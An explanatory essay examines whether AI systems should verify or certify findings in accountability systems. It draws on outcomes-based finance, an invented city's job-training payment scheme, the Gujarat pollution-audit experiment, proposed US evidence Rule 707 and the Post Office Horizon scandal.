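# AI as a neutral witness or verifier in human accountability systems

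## Accountability and the jobs inside it

In an accountability system, one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Parliaments, courts and benefit offices all run such systems, which depend on findings. A finding is a statement of what happened or how things stand, on which people base a judgement, such as that a factory exceeded its emission limit in March or that a claimant earned too much to qualify. Until recently, people produced most findings themselves by reading files, visiting sites and phoning people. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, can now do much of the reading. This raises the question of whether an AI should produce findings itself, or even certify them, which means issuing them so that others may act on them without checking them again.

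### An actor, a forum and consequences

Most scholars start from the definition of accountability that the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he wanted a sense narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum may question the actor and then judge, and consequences can follow. The forum can be a single person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court or an audit office.

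The definition excludes a fair amount of what people call accountability. An agency that publishes all its data is transparent, but there may be no particular forum examining the data. A ministry that consults the public before it acts is taking advice, whereas accountability comes afterward. An actor who reports to a forum with no power to act on the report is only supplying information. Bovens refers to consequences rather than sanctions partly because forums reward good conduct as well as punish bad, so both fines and payments for good results fit the definition.

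The body that establishes the facts need not be the body that acts on them. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce anything; parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. Giving fact-finding to a separate party is therefore an old practice, and an AI that only found facts would be taking on an existing role. Fact-finding is still part of accountability, though, rather than a preliminary to it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a survey of accountability in democracies, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose list of what accountability involves starts with "establishing facts" and then moves on to assigning responsibility, applying standards and sanctioning. The same survey warns that forums with large formal powers can be "paper tigers" if they are unwilling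 or unable to do the monitoring.

### Eight jobs

Take an invented city. It hires several training providers to help unemployed residents, and it pays a provider 2,000 dollars for each former participant who is in "decent work" six months after the course. There are 10,000 former participants, so the city could owe up to 20 million dollars. The providers are the actor, the city is the forum and the payment is the consequence. (The city is also an actor in its turn, since it must explain the 20 million to its council and its residents.)

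Eight jobs have to be done between the end of a course and the bank transfer: choosing what counts, collecting evidence, measuring, verifying, certifying, judging, imposing consequences and hearing appeals. One office may well do several of them, but it is useful to distinguish them because each fails in a different way when nobody is responsible for it.

Somebody has to choose what counts as decent work, including the hours, wage and type of contract. A scheme in Estonia shows how much such a choice matters. The government there is buying courses in the use of AI, and ERR News reported in *Eesti.ai trainers risk pay cuts if participant feedback falls short* that a provider gets the full price only if at least 75 percent of participants give feedback and their average score is at least 4 points. The provider gets half if 50 to 74.9 percent respond and the average is at least 3.5. This rule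 pays for satisfied participants, who may not have learned anything. It could still be a sensible rule, and an official, Katrin Isotamm, defended it in public. Where nobody does that, the rule tends to be based on whatever data are available, providers work towards it, and a resident who thinks it a bad rule has nobody to argue with. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, separates two meanings of "correct": that a system follows the rules people set for it, and that those are the right rules. Even flawless checking can establish only that the system follows the rules it was given.

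Collecting evidence is the dullest of the jobs and often the most expensive. In a development impact bond in Palestine, private investors pay for a jobs programme and get their money back if it works. The bond makes payments when people start jobs and when they keep them. According to Social Finance's *Frontier tech in outcomes-based financing*, the evidence consists of employment contracts, timesheets and sometimes observation at the workplace. ImpactAlpha reports that a similar bond in Colombia began without reliable data on who was working, and its partners turned to the labour ministry's records of social security contributions. Those records suit a scheme that pays for formal jobs, but in the invented city they would miss a cleaner whose employer pays her in cash. If nobody is responsible for such gaps, jobs without documents are treated as if they didn't exist.

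Measuring means applying the rule to the evidence to get a value, such as 31 hours a week at 17 dollars an hour in month six. Verifying means checking someone else's claim against evidence and saying whether it holds, and whoever does this is a verifier. A provider can measure its own results honestly, but it cannot verify them, because a verifier must not gain from the answer. If nobody is accountable for the measuring, the city has figures that no one can trace back to a document. Without someone accountable for the verifying, providers approve their own results and collect 2,000 dollars for each one.

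Then someone must certify the result, in practice by signing it, so that the city treasurer can pay without reopening the files. If nobody signs and takes responsibility, the city can end up paying on a provisional result because each official assumes that another has checked it. Kroll's example of this problem, known as "many hands", is the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself in 1996 after a software failure, at a direct cost of about 370 million dollars. Many of the programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers could have exposed the fault beforehand. None did, because each group kept to its own part of the project, and the inquiry later spread the responsibility across all of them.

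A certified finding that only 40 percent of a provider's trainees have decent work doesn't show whether the provider is at fault. It may have taught badly, or the town's largest employer may have closed. Deciding which is the job of judging, and American school districts have faced the same problem. Some now tie part of what they pay tutoring and software companies to students' results. Klein (2026), in *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?*, reports a caveat from the research organisation WestEd that the district must also do its part, by training its staff to use the product and making the right students available. If nobody is responsible for judging, people will blame the provider for a low number without asking whose fault it was.

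Imposing consequences means paying, withholding payment or ending the contract. The decision-maker is the person or body that decides what follows from a finding and answers for that decision. These decisions can hurt people who were never party to the contract. *The Devil Is in the DLIs* (Eldridge, 2026) warns that the US State Department's plan to tie health aid to indicators, under more than 30 agreements with other countries, may disrupt patients' care if officials design or measure the indicators badly. In the city, the people hurt would be trainees whose provider ran out of money halfway through a course. If no decision-maker had to answer for withholding the payment, the trainees would be told only that it had not come through.

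Last, somebody must hear appeals from providers and participants, and have the power to reopen the finding. Participants' own accounts of whether they have a job may be more accurate than any file. If nobody hears appeals, mistakes go uncorrected, and the city loses one of its better ways of learning that it makes them.

### Verification before payment

People already do the fourth job on this list for a living in outcomes-based finance, an umbrella term for arrangements that link funding to results agreed beforehand. *Outcomes-based financing in the new financing for development architecture*, an OECD working paper (Guerrero-Ruiz, Ridenour and colleagues, 2025), identifies three features common to all such arrangements: the parties define the outcomes at the start, at least part of the payment depends on those outcomes, and an independent party verifies them. The paper defines "independent"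 as impartial and free from conflicts of interest.

On their broad definition, the approach has tied nearly $120 billion of development finance to results over 15 years. Most of that is World Bank lending to governments, with around $61 billion in active operations in April 2025. Impact bonds like the one in Palestine account for far less, with estimates of the capital investors have put up ranging from $524 million to $765 million.

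The arrangement usually has three parties: an outcome buyer, a service provider and an independent verification agent. IFC's *Unlocking Social and Environmental Impact* (2025) describes the agent's verification as the trigger for the buyer's payment to the provider. The agent has to be independent of everyone with money at stake, including the buyer, who saves money on every outcome that fails the check. In May 2014, a social impact bond intermediary told Canadian parliamentarians that intermediaries did the monitoring along the way. To verify the results that trigger payment, the parties almost always brought in an outside firm, separate from the government, the intermediary and the investors (openparliament.ca, 2014).

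A scheme very similar to the invented city's opened in January 2026. It supports young people in Singapore and Thailand who are out of work and education. Donors release money when a participant completes training, finds a job and stays employed for at least six months. Independent audit partners validate each outcome before donors pay, according to Nation Thailand's *New initiative lets wealthy fund organisations helping unemployed youth in S'pore, Thailand* (2026).

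Larger schemes write the division of labour into their procedures. Slides from the Government Outcomes Lab at Oxford describe a health programme in Zimbabwe that kept contracting, provision of care, verification, invoicing and payment as separate steps and gave verification to an outside agency, Cordaid. Guerrero-Ruiz and colleagues also found that institutions decided in advance who validates results and who authorises payments.

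This checking costs money and time. Funders economise by checking only a sample of claims, or by checking small payments lightly and auditing large ones thoroughly. The British aid ministry warned its staff that paying by results may be the wrong approach where a result is too costly to verify. But World Bank teams that had regarded independent verification as a burden told Guerrero-Ruiz and colleagues that they came to value it for the credibility it gave their results.

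Even a good verifier who confirms that a woman has a job has not shown that the training got it for her. For that, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without the programme. Guerrero-Ruiz and colleagues report such estimates for employment, including a rise of nearly 16 percent in the probability of formal work six months after Colombia's first employment bond. They add that in most cases the data cannot separate the effect of paying by results from the effect of the training itself. The verifier in the invented city has the easier task of confirming that people are in decent work, because the city pays for that outcome whatever caused it.

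### What AI does there already

Many people see promise in using technology to collect data and verify outcomes in outcomes-based contracts, but it is not widely used, according to Social Finance, a British organisation that works on these contracts. *Making social bonds work at scale* (Nawrot and Walkowicz, 2025) examines whether AI could reduce the administrative and reporting work that social bonds require.

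Columbia University's seminar summary *AI, Impact, and Trust* (2026) describes the nearest thing to an AI verifier in commercial use. One speaker came from a firm that checks whether investment funds live up to their claims of doing good. Its analysts used to spend several weeks on a fund's documents. The firm now has a platform that analyses the documents, compares the fund with its peers and produces an indicative rating. The speaker named careful human oversight as one of the things that make such ratings trustworthy. The firm assesses a fund's manager and the manager's procedures, and nobody is paid because a particular claim passed.

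The World Bank is using AI one step earlier, in choosing contractors. Michael Osborne, one of its procurement specialists, said in 2026 that bid evaluation reports that once took months or even more than a year now take under 30 minutes (Nation Thailand, *AI procurement leap*). Osborne was presenting the system, and his claim doesn't show whether the faster reports are accurate.

*Automated technical verification of health economic models using a generative AI agent* (2026), a conference abstract, compares an AI agent's checks with expert review. The agent used a checklist to check models of the costs and benefits of treatments. It was fast and its results were reproducible. The errors it most often missed were those that take judgement about how a model should be built, such as carrying survival figures forward inappropriately. The researchers concluded that conceptual validity remains a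 human responsibility. Payslips are simpler than survival models, so the result applies to them only loosely, but it suggests that an AI may do well on a job's listed checks and badly on the unlisted ones.

In none of these cases does an AI's own verdict release a payment for an outcome.

### The city's proposal

In the invented city, an official now proposes having an AI verify every claim by reading each former participant's payslips, messages and employer records. The AI would check all 10,000 claims if necessary, whereas human auditors could check only a sample.

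Under the proposal, the AI could take on jobs beyond verification without anyone in the city deciding to hand them over. Suppose it assesses a man who works 24 hours a week, whose payslips are in order and whose messages show that his employer twice paid him late. If the city's rule doesn't cover late pay, the AI's yes or no also decides what counts as decent work. If the treasurer pays from the AI's list without checking further, its output also serves as certification, and if the contract makes payment automatic, it serves as the consequence too. Each percentage point of error across the 10,000 means 100 people misclassified. The official has not said whether the council should treat the AI as a witness (a source that reports a fact and can be questioned about it) or as an instrument (a device whose readings people vouch for).

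Kroll holds that the people who create, operate and control computer systems must answer for what those systems cause. Applied to the city, this means people still count as running the system if, for each of the eight jobs, some person or body must explain the result to those it affects and has the power and knowledge to change it. The question is which of these jobs, if any, an AI may take while people still run the system in this sense.

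## The case for letting an AI verify

The city official who wants an AI to check all 10,000 claims has a good case, for four separate reasons. An AI can read every file, while human auditors can read only some. It checks each file against the same question, while two auditors may interpret the same rule differently. The city can test it beforehand on files whose answers people already know, and can run it again on any disputed file. The training providers don't pay it, so it can't lose a fee by rejecting a claim.

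If all of this holds, a woman whose hours fell from 31 to 22 a week would get the same verdict whichever provider trained her. A provider that invented jobs could no longer hope that the fake jobs would fall outside the sample, and the city could fund courses with money it now spends on auditors. In Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025), Alan Shark makes a similar case for using AI to audit other AI systems, arguing that it can work through millions of data points without getting tired.

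### Reading every file

There is strong evidence that AI can check more records than people can. Since 2021 California has required its counties to find and strike racial covenants, clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. For Santa Clara County, which has 24 million property records, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues trained a language model to find the clauses (*AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, 2025). They estimate that one employee would need almost ten years, at a cost of $1.4 million, to review the 5.2 million pages from 1907 to 1978. The model took six days and cost $258.

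It was also accurate. On a test set of real deeds, every deed it flagged contained a covenant (a precision of 1.0), and it found 99 percent of the covenants (a recall of 0.99). Keyword searches had a false positive rate of 28.9 percent, partly because "white" can be a surname or a street name. The county's lawyers still review each covenant it finds before anyone strikes a clause.

General-purpose models cost more than that but are still very cheap. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that scoring 100,000 sermons on ten attributes costs between $43 and $1,083, depending on the model, compared with about $700,000 for people earning $15 an hour. The method also works beyond text. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI measurement in economics, describes models that turn satellite images into measures of poverty, deforestation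 and pollution over large areas. It also notes that when ready-made models aren't accurate enough, researchers must first pay for training data and customisation. The $258 in Santa Clara presumably covers only running the model, not the years of work that went into it.

Reading every claim is worthwhile in a scheme that pays per person. A random sample of 400 claims would let the city estimate the share of trainees in decent work to within about 5 percentage points, which is 500 people, or $1 million. If five providers split the sample evenly, the margin for each provider's own share widens to about 11 points. The sample also can't show which of the other 9,600 claims are false.

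Reading every file doesn't verify every job. In Santa Clara, the county is looking for the deed itself, whereas a payslip is only evidence of a job, and the provider that wants the $2,000 may have supplied it.

### The same rule for everyone

Asirvatham and his co-authors built software that puts every item to OpenAI's GPT models with the same wording, definitions and settings. Testing it against more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled, they found GPT "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". (Two of the three did the work at OpenAI, which sells the models.)

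Models did less well in other comparisons. In *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), two people and GPT-5.4 labelled the same material under a written scheme. The study reports agreement as kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two people reached 0.78 with each other, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.60 with each of them. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) recounts a test in which Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had a model redo 27 labelling tasks from social science. Median accuracy was 0.85, but on nine tasks either precision or recall fell below 0.5. In the city, recall below 0.5 would mean refusing payment for more than half of the people who do have decent work. Models have improved a good deal since 2023, but Pangakis and his co-authors argued that difficult concepts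 and odd texts continue to cause errors as models improve, so each new task needs its own test against human labels.

All these figures measure agreement with people, not consistency. A verifier that always accepts 25 hours a week when the rule requires 30 is consistent but wrong. Two models can even share an interpretation that people don't. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), labels from GPT-4 and Llama matched each other much better than either model's labels matched human ones.

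Still, the human figure of 0.78 supports the official. Two people using the same written scheme disagreed on some cases, and two auditors in the city would too, so some trainees' results would depend on which auditor reviewed their file. Using a single AI with a single set of instructions removes that element of luck.

An AI can verify something only after somebody has chosen the model and written its instructions, and the evidence conflicts on how much those choices matter. Asirvatham and his co-authors found that results barely changed with the wording of the instructions. Dell and Rambachan report that changing the model or the instructions can alter the size of an estimate and even its direction. They cite Baumann and colleagues (2025), who redid labelling tasks from 21 published papers and found that a handful of rewordings could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

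The two findings can be reconciled. Asirvatham and his co-authors tested clear instructions that all meant the same thing, whereas Dell and Rambachan also count changes of model and prompting strategy. Two sets of labels can also differ little case by case and still produce different totals. If a new wording moved 2 percent of the city's verdicts in one direction, the bill would change by $400,000. The city would therefore have to settle the wording before the first claim arrived and not change it afterward.

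### Running it again

The city can test an AI in ways that would be awkward with a human auditor, who would remember earlier copies of a file. For example, the city can submit two copies that differ only in the trainee's name, or lower the hours bit by bit until the verdict changes.

A second run may not match the first, because language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. Asirvatham and colleagues don't promise perfect reproducibility, and point out that no human could either. The city can manage this by running a file ten times and giving it to a person if the verdicts split six to four.

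A vendor that changes or withdraws the model causes more trouble. Dell and Rambachan warn that companies frequently retire their proprietary models, which leaves researchers unable to reproduce their own results. If the city refuses a claim in June and the vendor retires the model in December, the city can't rerun that model for the provider's appeal in March. It can run the successor on the file, but that produces only the successor's result. A model change also makes years harder to compare. If the share of trainees in decent work rises from 60 to 64 percent in the year of an update, either the trainees did better or the new model counts more jobs as decent. The city can find out which only if it ran both models on the same files before losing access to the old one.

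One solution is to use an open model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Surani and his colleagues customised one called Mistral and released the result, so Santa Clara can rerun it for as long as it has a suitable computer. They estimated that the same review would have cost $13,634 with GPT-3.5 and $47,944 with GPT-4 Turbo, both more than with the open model. An open model won't always be the best choice, because some are less accurate. In the 2026 labelling study, the three small open models did far worse than GPT-5.4. A city that prefers a vendor's model can ask for a contract that keeps the same version available until the last appeal is over.

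### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on the official's remaining argument, that the providers don't pay the AI, comes from an experiment without AI. The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plants used to hire and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for them for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

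| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | One unannounced round at the end | A random fifth of readings, throughout |

The control plants paid their auditors less than a proper audit cost, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings. To measure false reporting, staff from independent engineering colleges went back to the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. The researchers then compared the share of readings under the legal limit in the auditors' reports with the share in the colleges' measurements.

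Auditors in the control group reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher than the repeat measurements showed. They reported 93 percent of plants as under the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed 59 percent over it. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of that drop came from the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

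The auditors were largely the same. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The experiment changed whom the auditors depended on for their fee and what happened if they got a reading wrong. It can't show which part of the package mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it together. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this part helped. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors.

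An AI that read every control plant's report would have concluded that most of the plants were compliant. It might have noticed, as the researchers did, that 73 percent of the particle readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Someone the plant wasn't paying had to go there and measure to learn the true levels.

For the city, the AI's independence depends on the vendor's contract, because the company that configures the model has a financial interest even though the model does not. If each provider may choose and pay its own vendor, the vendors are in the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the reform, and those that pass more claims will win more customers. A vendor can pass more claims without falsifying anything, by trying several wordings of the model's instructions and keeping the most generous. If the city instead pays the vendor and renews the contract when spending falls,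 the vendor has an incentive to reject more claims.

Something like this already exists in carbon markets. *AI for Impact at Scale*, Sajid's set of case studies for the mobile industry body GSMA, describes Varaha, which develops carbon projects with small farmers and sells the resulting credits. Its AI uses satellite images, sensors and farmers' photographs to work out how much carbon a project has stored. Varaha usually keeps 20 to 25 percent of the credits' value, so it earns more when its own system reports more carbon. The figures may be sound, but buyers have reason to trust them mainly because outside bodies, such as the registries Verra and Puro.earth, still audit the projects and issue the credits.

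Of the official's four arguments, cheap coverage most clearly depends on AI, because human auditors could not read 10,000 files for a few hundred dollars. A machine can also treat files uniformly and repeat a run more easily than people can, provided the city controls the model and its instructions. Independence does not require AI, since the city could get it with human auditors. An AI vendor would need much the same terms that worked in Gujarat: someone other than the providers picks the vendor, the fee doesn't depend on the verdicts, and people recheck a random share of those verdicts.

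## Whether an AI can be a witness

The terms that worked in Gujarat cover who picks and pays a verifier, but not what happens when somebody thinks the verifier got a case wrong. Suppose the city's AI marks a hospital cleaner as not in decent work, and her training provider loses $2,000 and objects. If a human auditor had made the decision, the provider could ask her which documents she had read, whether she had phoned the hospital and why she ignored a second employer. She would have to answer, and she could lose the contract if her answers were bad enough. Courts have long experience of deciding whose word to accept and under what conditions, and since 2023 a committee of the American federal courts has been trying to work out how to treat AI. Much of that debate also applies to the city.

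### Who answers for the evidence

Classifying an AI as either a witness or an instrument is too coarse for courts. They also distinguish witnesses who saw something from experts who worked something out, and distinguish both from the judge.

| Source | What it supplies | Who answers for it | How others test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument (a time clock at the hospital) | A reading | The people who made, maintained and used it | Comparison with a known standard |
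| Eyewitness (a co-worker on the same shift) | A report of what she saw or heard | The eyewitness | Cross-examination |
| Expert (a forensic accountant) | A conclusion drawn from data by some method | The expert, for the method and how she applied it | Scrutiny of the method, then cross-examination |
| Judge (the city's appeals officer) | A ruling on what the evidence proves | The judge, by giving reasons | Appeal |

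An AI can act as an instrument, an expert or a judge. When the city's AI copies "31 hours" from a payslip, it acts as an instrument. When it infers from a string of text messages that the hospital often sends the cleaner home early without pay, it acts as an expert. If it then outputs "not decent work" and the treasurer pays from the list, it has acted as a judge. A judge isn't strictly a source of evidence, but an AI's verdict can look like evidence and still work as a ruling. The AI can't be an eyewitness, because it was never at the hospital and has only other people's documents.

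The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, made a similar distinction in November 2026. It recommended that people who testify to facts should declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI for the substance of a report if they disclosed it in enough detail for others to examine the method, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026). The difference makes sense because an expert can answer for a method that includes software, whereas an eyewitness's statement is valuable for what she saw, and software can't add to that.

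### What makes a person's word usable

Human testimony goes wrong when the witness misperceived the event, misremembers it or is lying. Courts guard against this with oaths, cross-examination and penalties for perjury. Only some of these errors and safeguards apply to an AI's output.

Reading a file is a kind of perception, but it is limited to what the file contains. An AI's memory is in one way better than a person's, because the city can store the documents, instructions and output exactly. But the model retains nothing of the case unless someone has built a way to carry information over. Without one, a model asked in March about a verdict from the previous June would have to read the file again and could not recall its first reading.

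Whether an AI can be sincere is harder to settle, because a sincere witness believes what she says and philosophers dispute whether language models believe anything. A machine's output can still be false because somebody wanted it to be. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, carried software that detected an emissions test and reduced the exhaust gases only while it ran. A model will recite an oath on request, but it can't be fined or imprisoned for breaking it. The vendor, or the official who chose the vendor, can be penalized, but then that party is accountable rather than the model.

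The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that a machine without a mind can still raise the problems that witnesses raise, if the jury has to rely on its credibility. A jury relies on the credibility of a program that reports how likely it is that a DNA sample contains the defendant's DNA, because no juror can check its result. It doesn't rely on a microscope in this way when an expert describes what she saw through it. In a 2016 New York murder case, two such DNA programs analysed the same data. One result pointed to the defendant and the other was inconclusive.

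Roth proposes safeguards suited to machines, rather than an oath. These include letting the other side test the program before trial, disclosing its results in similar cases and letting lawyers challenge it with inconsistent outputs. Sometimes a designer or operator would have to testify. She also argues that a machine can count as a "witness" under the US Constitution's Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. She uses the term to subject a machine's output to more scrutiny, not to make it more believable.

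Philosophers disagree about whether testimony needs a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that it does. When a speaker tells somebody something, the speaker accepts responsibility for its truth, and this gives the listener part of their reason to believe it. A photograph may be better evidence of an affair than a friend's word, but nobody has vouched for what it shows. Jennifer Lackey replies in *Learning from Words* (2008) that the listener gains knowledge because the statement is reliable. An eavesdropper can learn as much as the person being spoken to, although the speaker gave the eavesdropper no assurance.

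On Lackey's view, the city can learn from an AI's output if the output is reliable enough. Moran could agree, since people learn from thermometers, but he would deny that the AI had told anyone anything. An accountability system doesn't have to settle this dispute. It needs reliable findings and, however reliable they are, a person who vouches for them and whom others can hold responsible if they are false.

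### A rule for evidence without an expert

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The same test applies to an expert's use of AI. But a party could avoid the test by replacing the expert with a technician who typed a question into the AI and printed the answer.

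Proposed Rule 707 was an attempt to close this gap. Under the 2025 text, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence from a human witness would. The text exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the text for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

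In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), counted 59 written comments on the rule by the February deadline. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to its scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes computer printouts. The American Association for Justice, a bar association, feared that courts would start applying the rule's test to location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely.

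The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers raised a different concern in its comment (NACDL (2026)), objecting that the text "assumes that evidence will be presented without an expert". The rule is meant to stop parties from avoiding experts, but they might learn from it how to do so.

The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. The main change is that the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced it. The court may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

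The accompanying note lists what a judge should consider: whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side has access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable, although an expert can overcome this by explaining the training and proving a low error rate. The city could use most of this list. For instance, it would have to ask whether the vendor tested its model on cleaners with two employers or only on office workers with one.

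The committee is uneasy about the trial even when a system passes. Furman reports the committee's view that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". The opposing party can present studies, call its own expert or show that the system has contradicted itself, but according to the draft note "the inability to cross-examine is a concern". The note therefore suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. This is a warning against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

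Members and guests disagreed at the May meeting about whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice said that AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court, and that the department would rather have no rule. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said her colleagues were already seeing it. She gave the example of software that copies a phone's contents. A plain copy may need no expert, she said, but if someone feeds it into an AI tool that infers who was close to whom, the result is an opinion. Roth, who attended as a guest, agreed and added that under current law a judge could admit such an opinion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

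Owens's distinction between an instrument and an expert may be the most practical one anybody has offered, but it is hard to write into a rule. The committee decided unanimously to keep discussing the redraft and to hear from specialists, and it held expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Rule 707 is not in force and may never take effect.

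### A police officer and a chatbot

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the same gap differently. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

If the officer's source were a neighbour, the hearsay rule would usually stop him from repeating what the neighbour said. A witness generally can't repeat another person's out-of-court statement to prove that it was true, because the other side can't question that person. The rule now covers only statements by people. Bellin would extend it to statements by AI and apply the exceptions courts already use to admit some hearsay.

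The committee had considered the hearsay rule and thought it a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which isn't possible with an AI. Bellin could reply that this is a reason to exclude the AI's statement, since the law excludes many human statements when nobody can bring the speaker to court.

Under the redrafted Rule 707, whether the judge admitted the officer's evidence would depend on its reliability. If he had given ChatGPT the phone records and witness statements and asked who did it, the answer would be the kind of analysis that normally needs an expert. The prosecutor would have to give notice and, ordinarily, produce someone who could explain how ChatGPT reliably identifies culprits, and it is hard to imagine who could. Under Bellin's proposal, the judge would exclude the evidence without first assessing its reliability, unless an exception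 applied, because the officer would be repeating an AI's statement to prove that it was true.

Both routes would probably exclude this testimony, but they would differ in some other cases. Suppose ChatGPT concluded only that a man in a blurry video looked like the defendant. A person who knows the defendant can sometimes say this without being an expert, so Rule 707, which depends on Rule 702, might not apply, while Bellin's rule would. Bellin's rule also has a problem, because some hearsay exceptions rest on human psychology. The exception for things people blurt out in shock, for example, assumes that they have had no time to invent anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to software, so courts would have to choose carefully which exceptions to carry over.

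Neither proposal would bind the city, because rules of evidence govern trials and officials make most decisions about contracts and benefits outside trials. A payments office can accept an AI's conclusion today without meeting either test.

### The records that courts believed

The worst recent failure of machine evidence involved Horizon, an accounting system without AI that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, recorded their transactions in it, and it calculated how much money each branch should have. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the subpostmaster as a thief. Horizon's figures reportedly led to more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

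The law had recently made computer records easier to use as evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice, and courts returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. There is a case for the repeal, since requiring proof that even routine office software works would delay trials.

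A presumption decides what a court will take as true and which side must show otherwise. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that a presumption leads to miscarriages of justice when it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it. A subpostmaster needed evidence of faults to rebut the presumption, but she had only her branch's receipts and her own word. The people who held that evidence were on the other side or worked for its supplier, Fujitsu, which had the code and the error logs.

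In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Courts, and later Parliament, have overturned hundreds of convictions.

The courts had in effect treated Horizon as an instrument, which it was. An instrument is safe to rely on only if somebody is accountable for its accuracy, and calling an expert doesn't guarantee that. In some prosecutions the Post Office relied on evidence from a Fujitsu engineer, and in 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that the engineer had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The vendor's own employee could therefore satisfy a rule that requires an expert to explain the system. The American draft's questions about independent evaluators and the other side's access may do more good than the expert.

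The American redraft would probably not have covered Horizon, because it defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Horizon is a program that adds up a branch's transactions. Replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" answered the objection about printouts, but it probably also excluded the case that best shows why printouts need checking.

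The British government has proposed drawing the line elsewhere. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January. According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not what a device merely captures or records. Sarah Sackman, then justice minister, criticised "blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence, Computer Weekly reported. The academics of Probable Futures argued in their submission that the burden of proving a system reliable should move to the prosecution and the developers.

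The call closed in April 2025. The ministry still lists it as closed, under a government that left office in 2026, and there is no sign of a new law. The presumption the Post Office relied on appears to still be in force in England and Wales.

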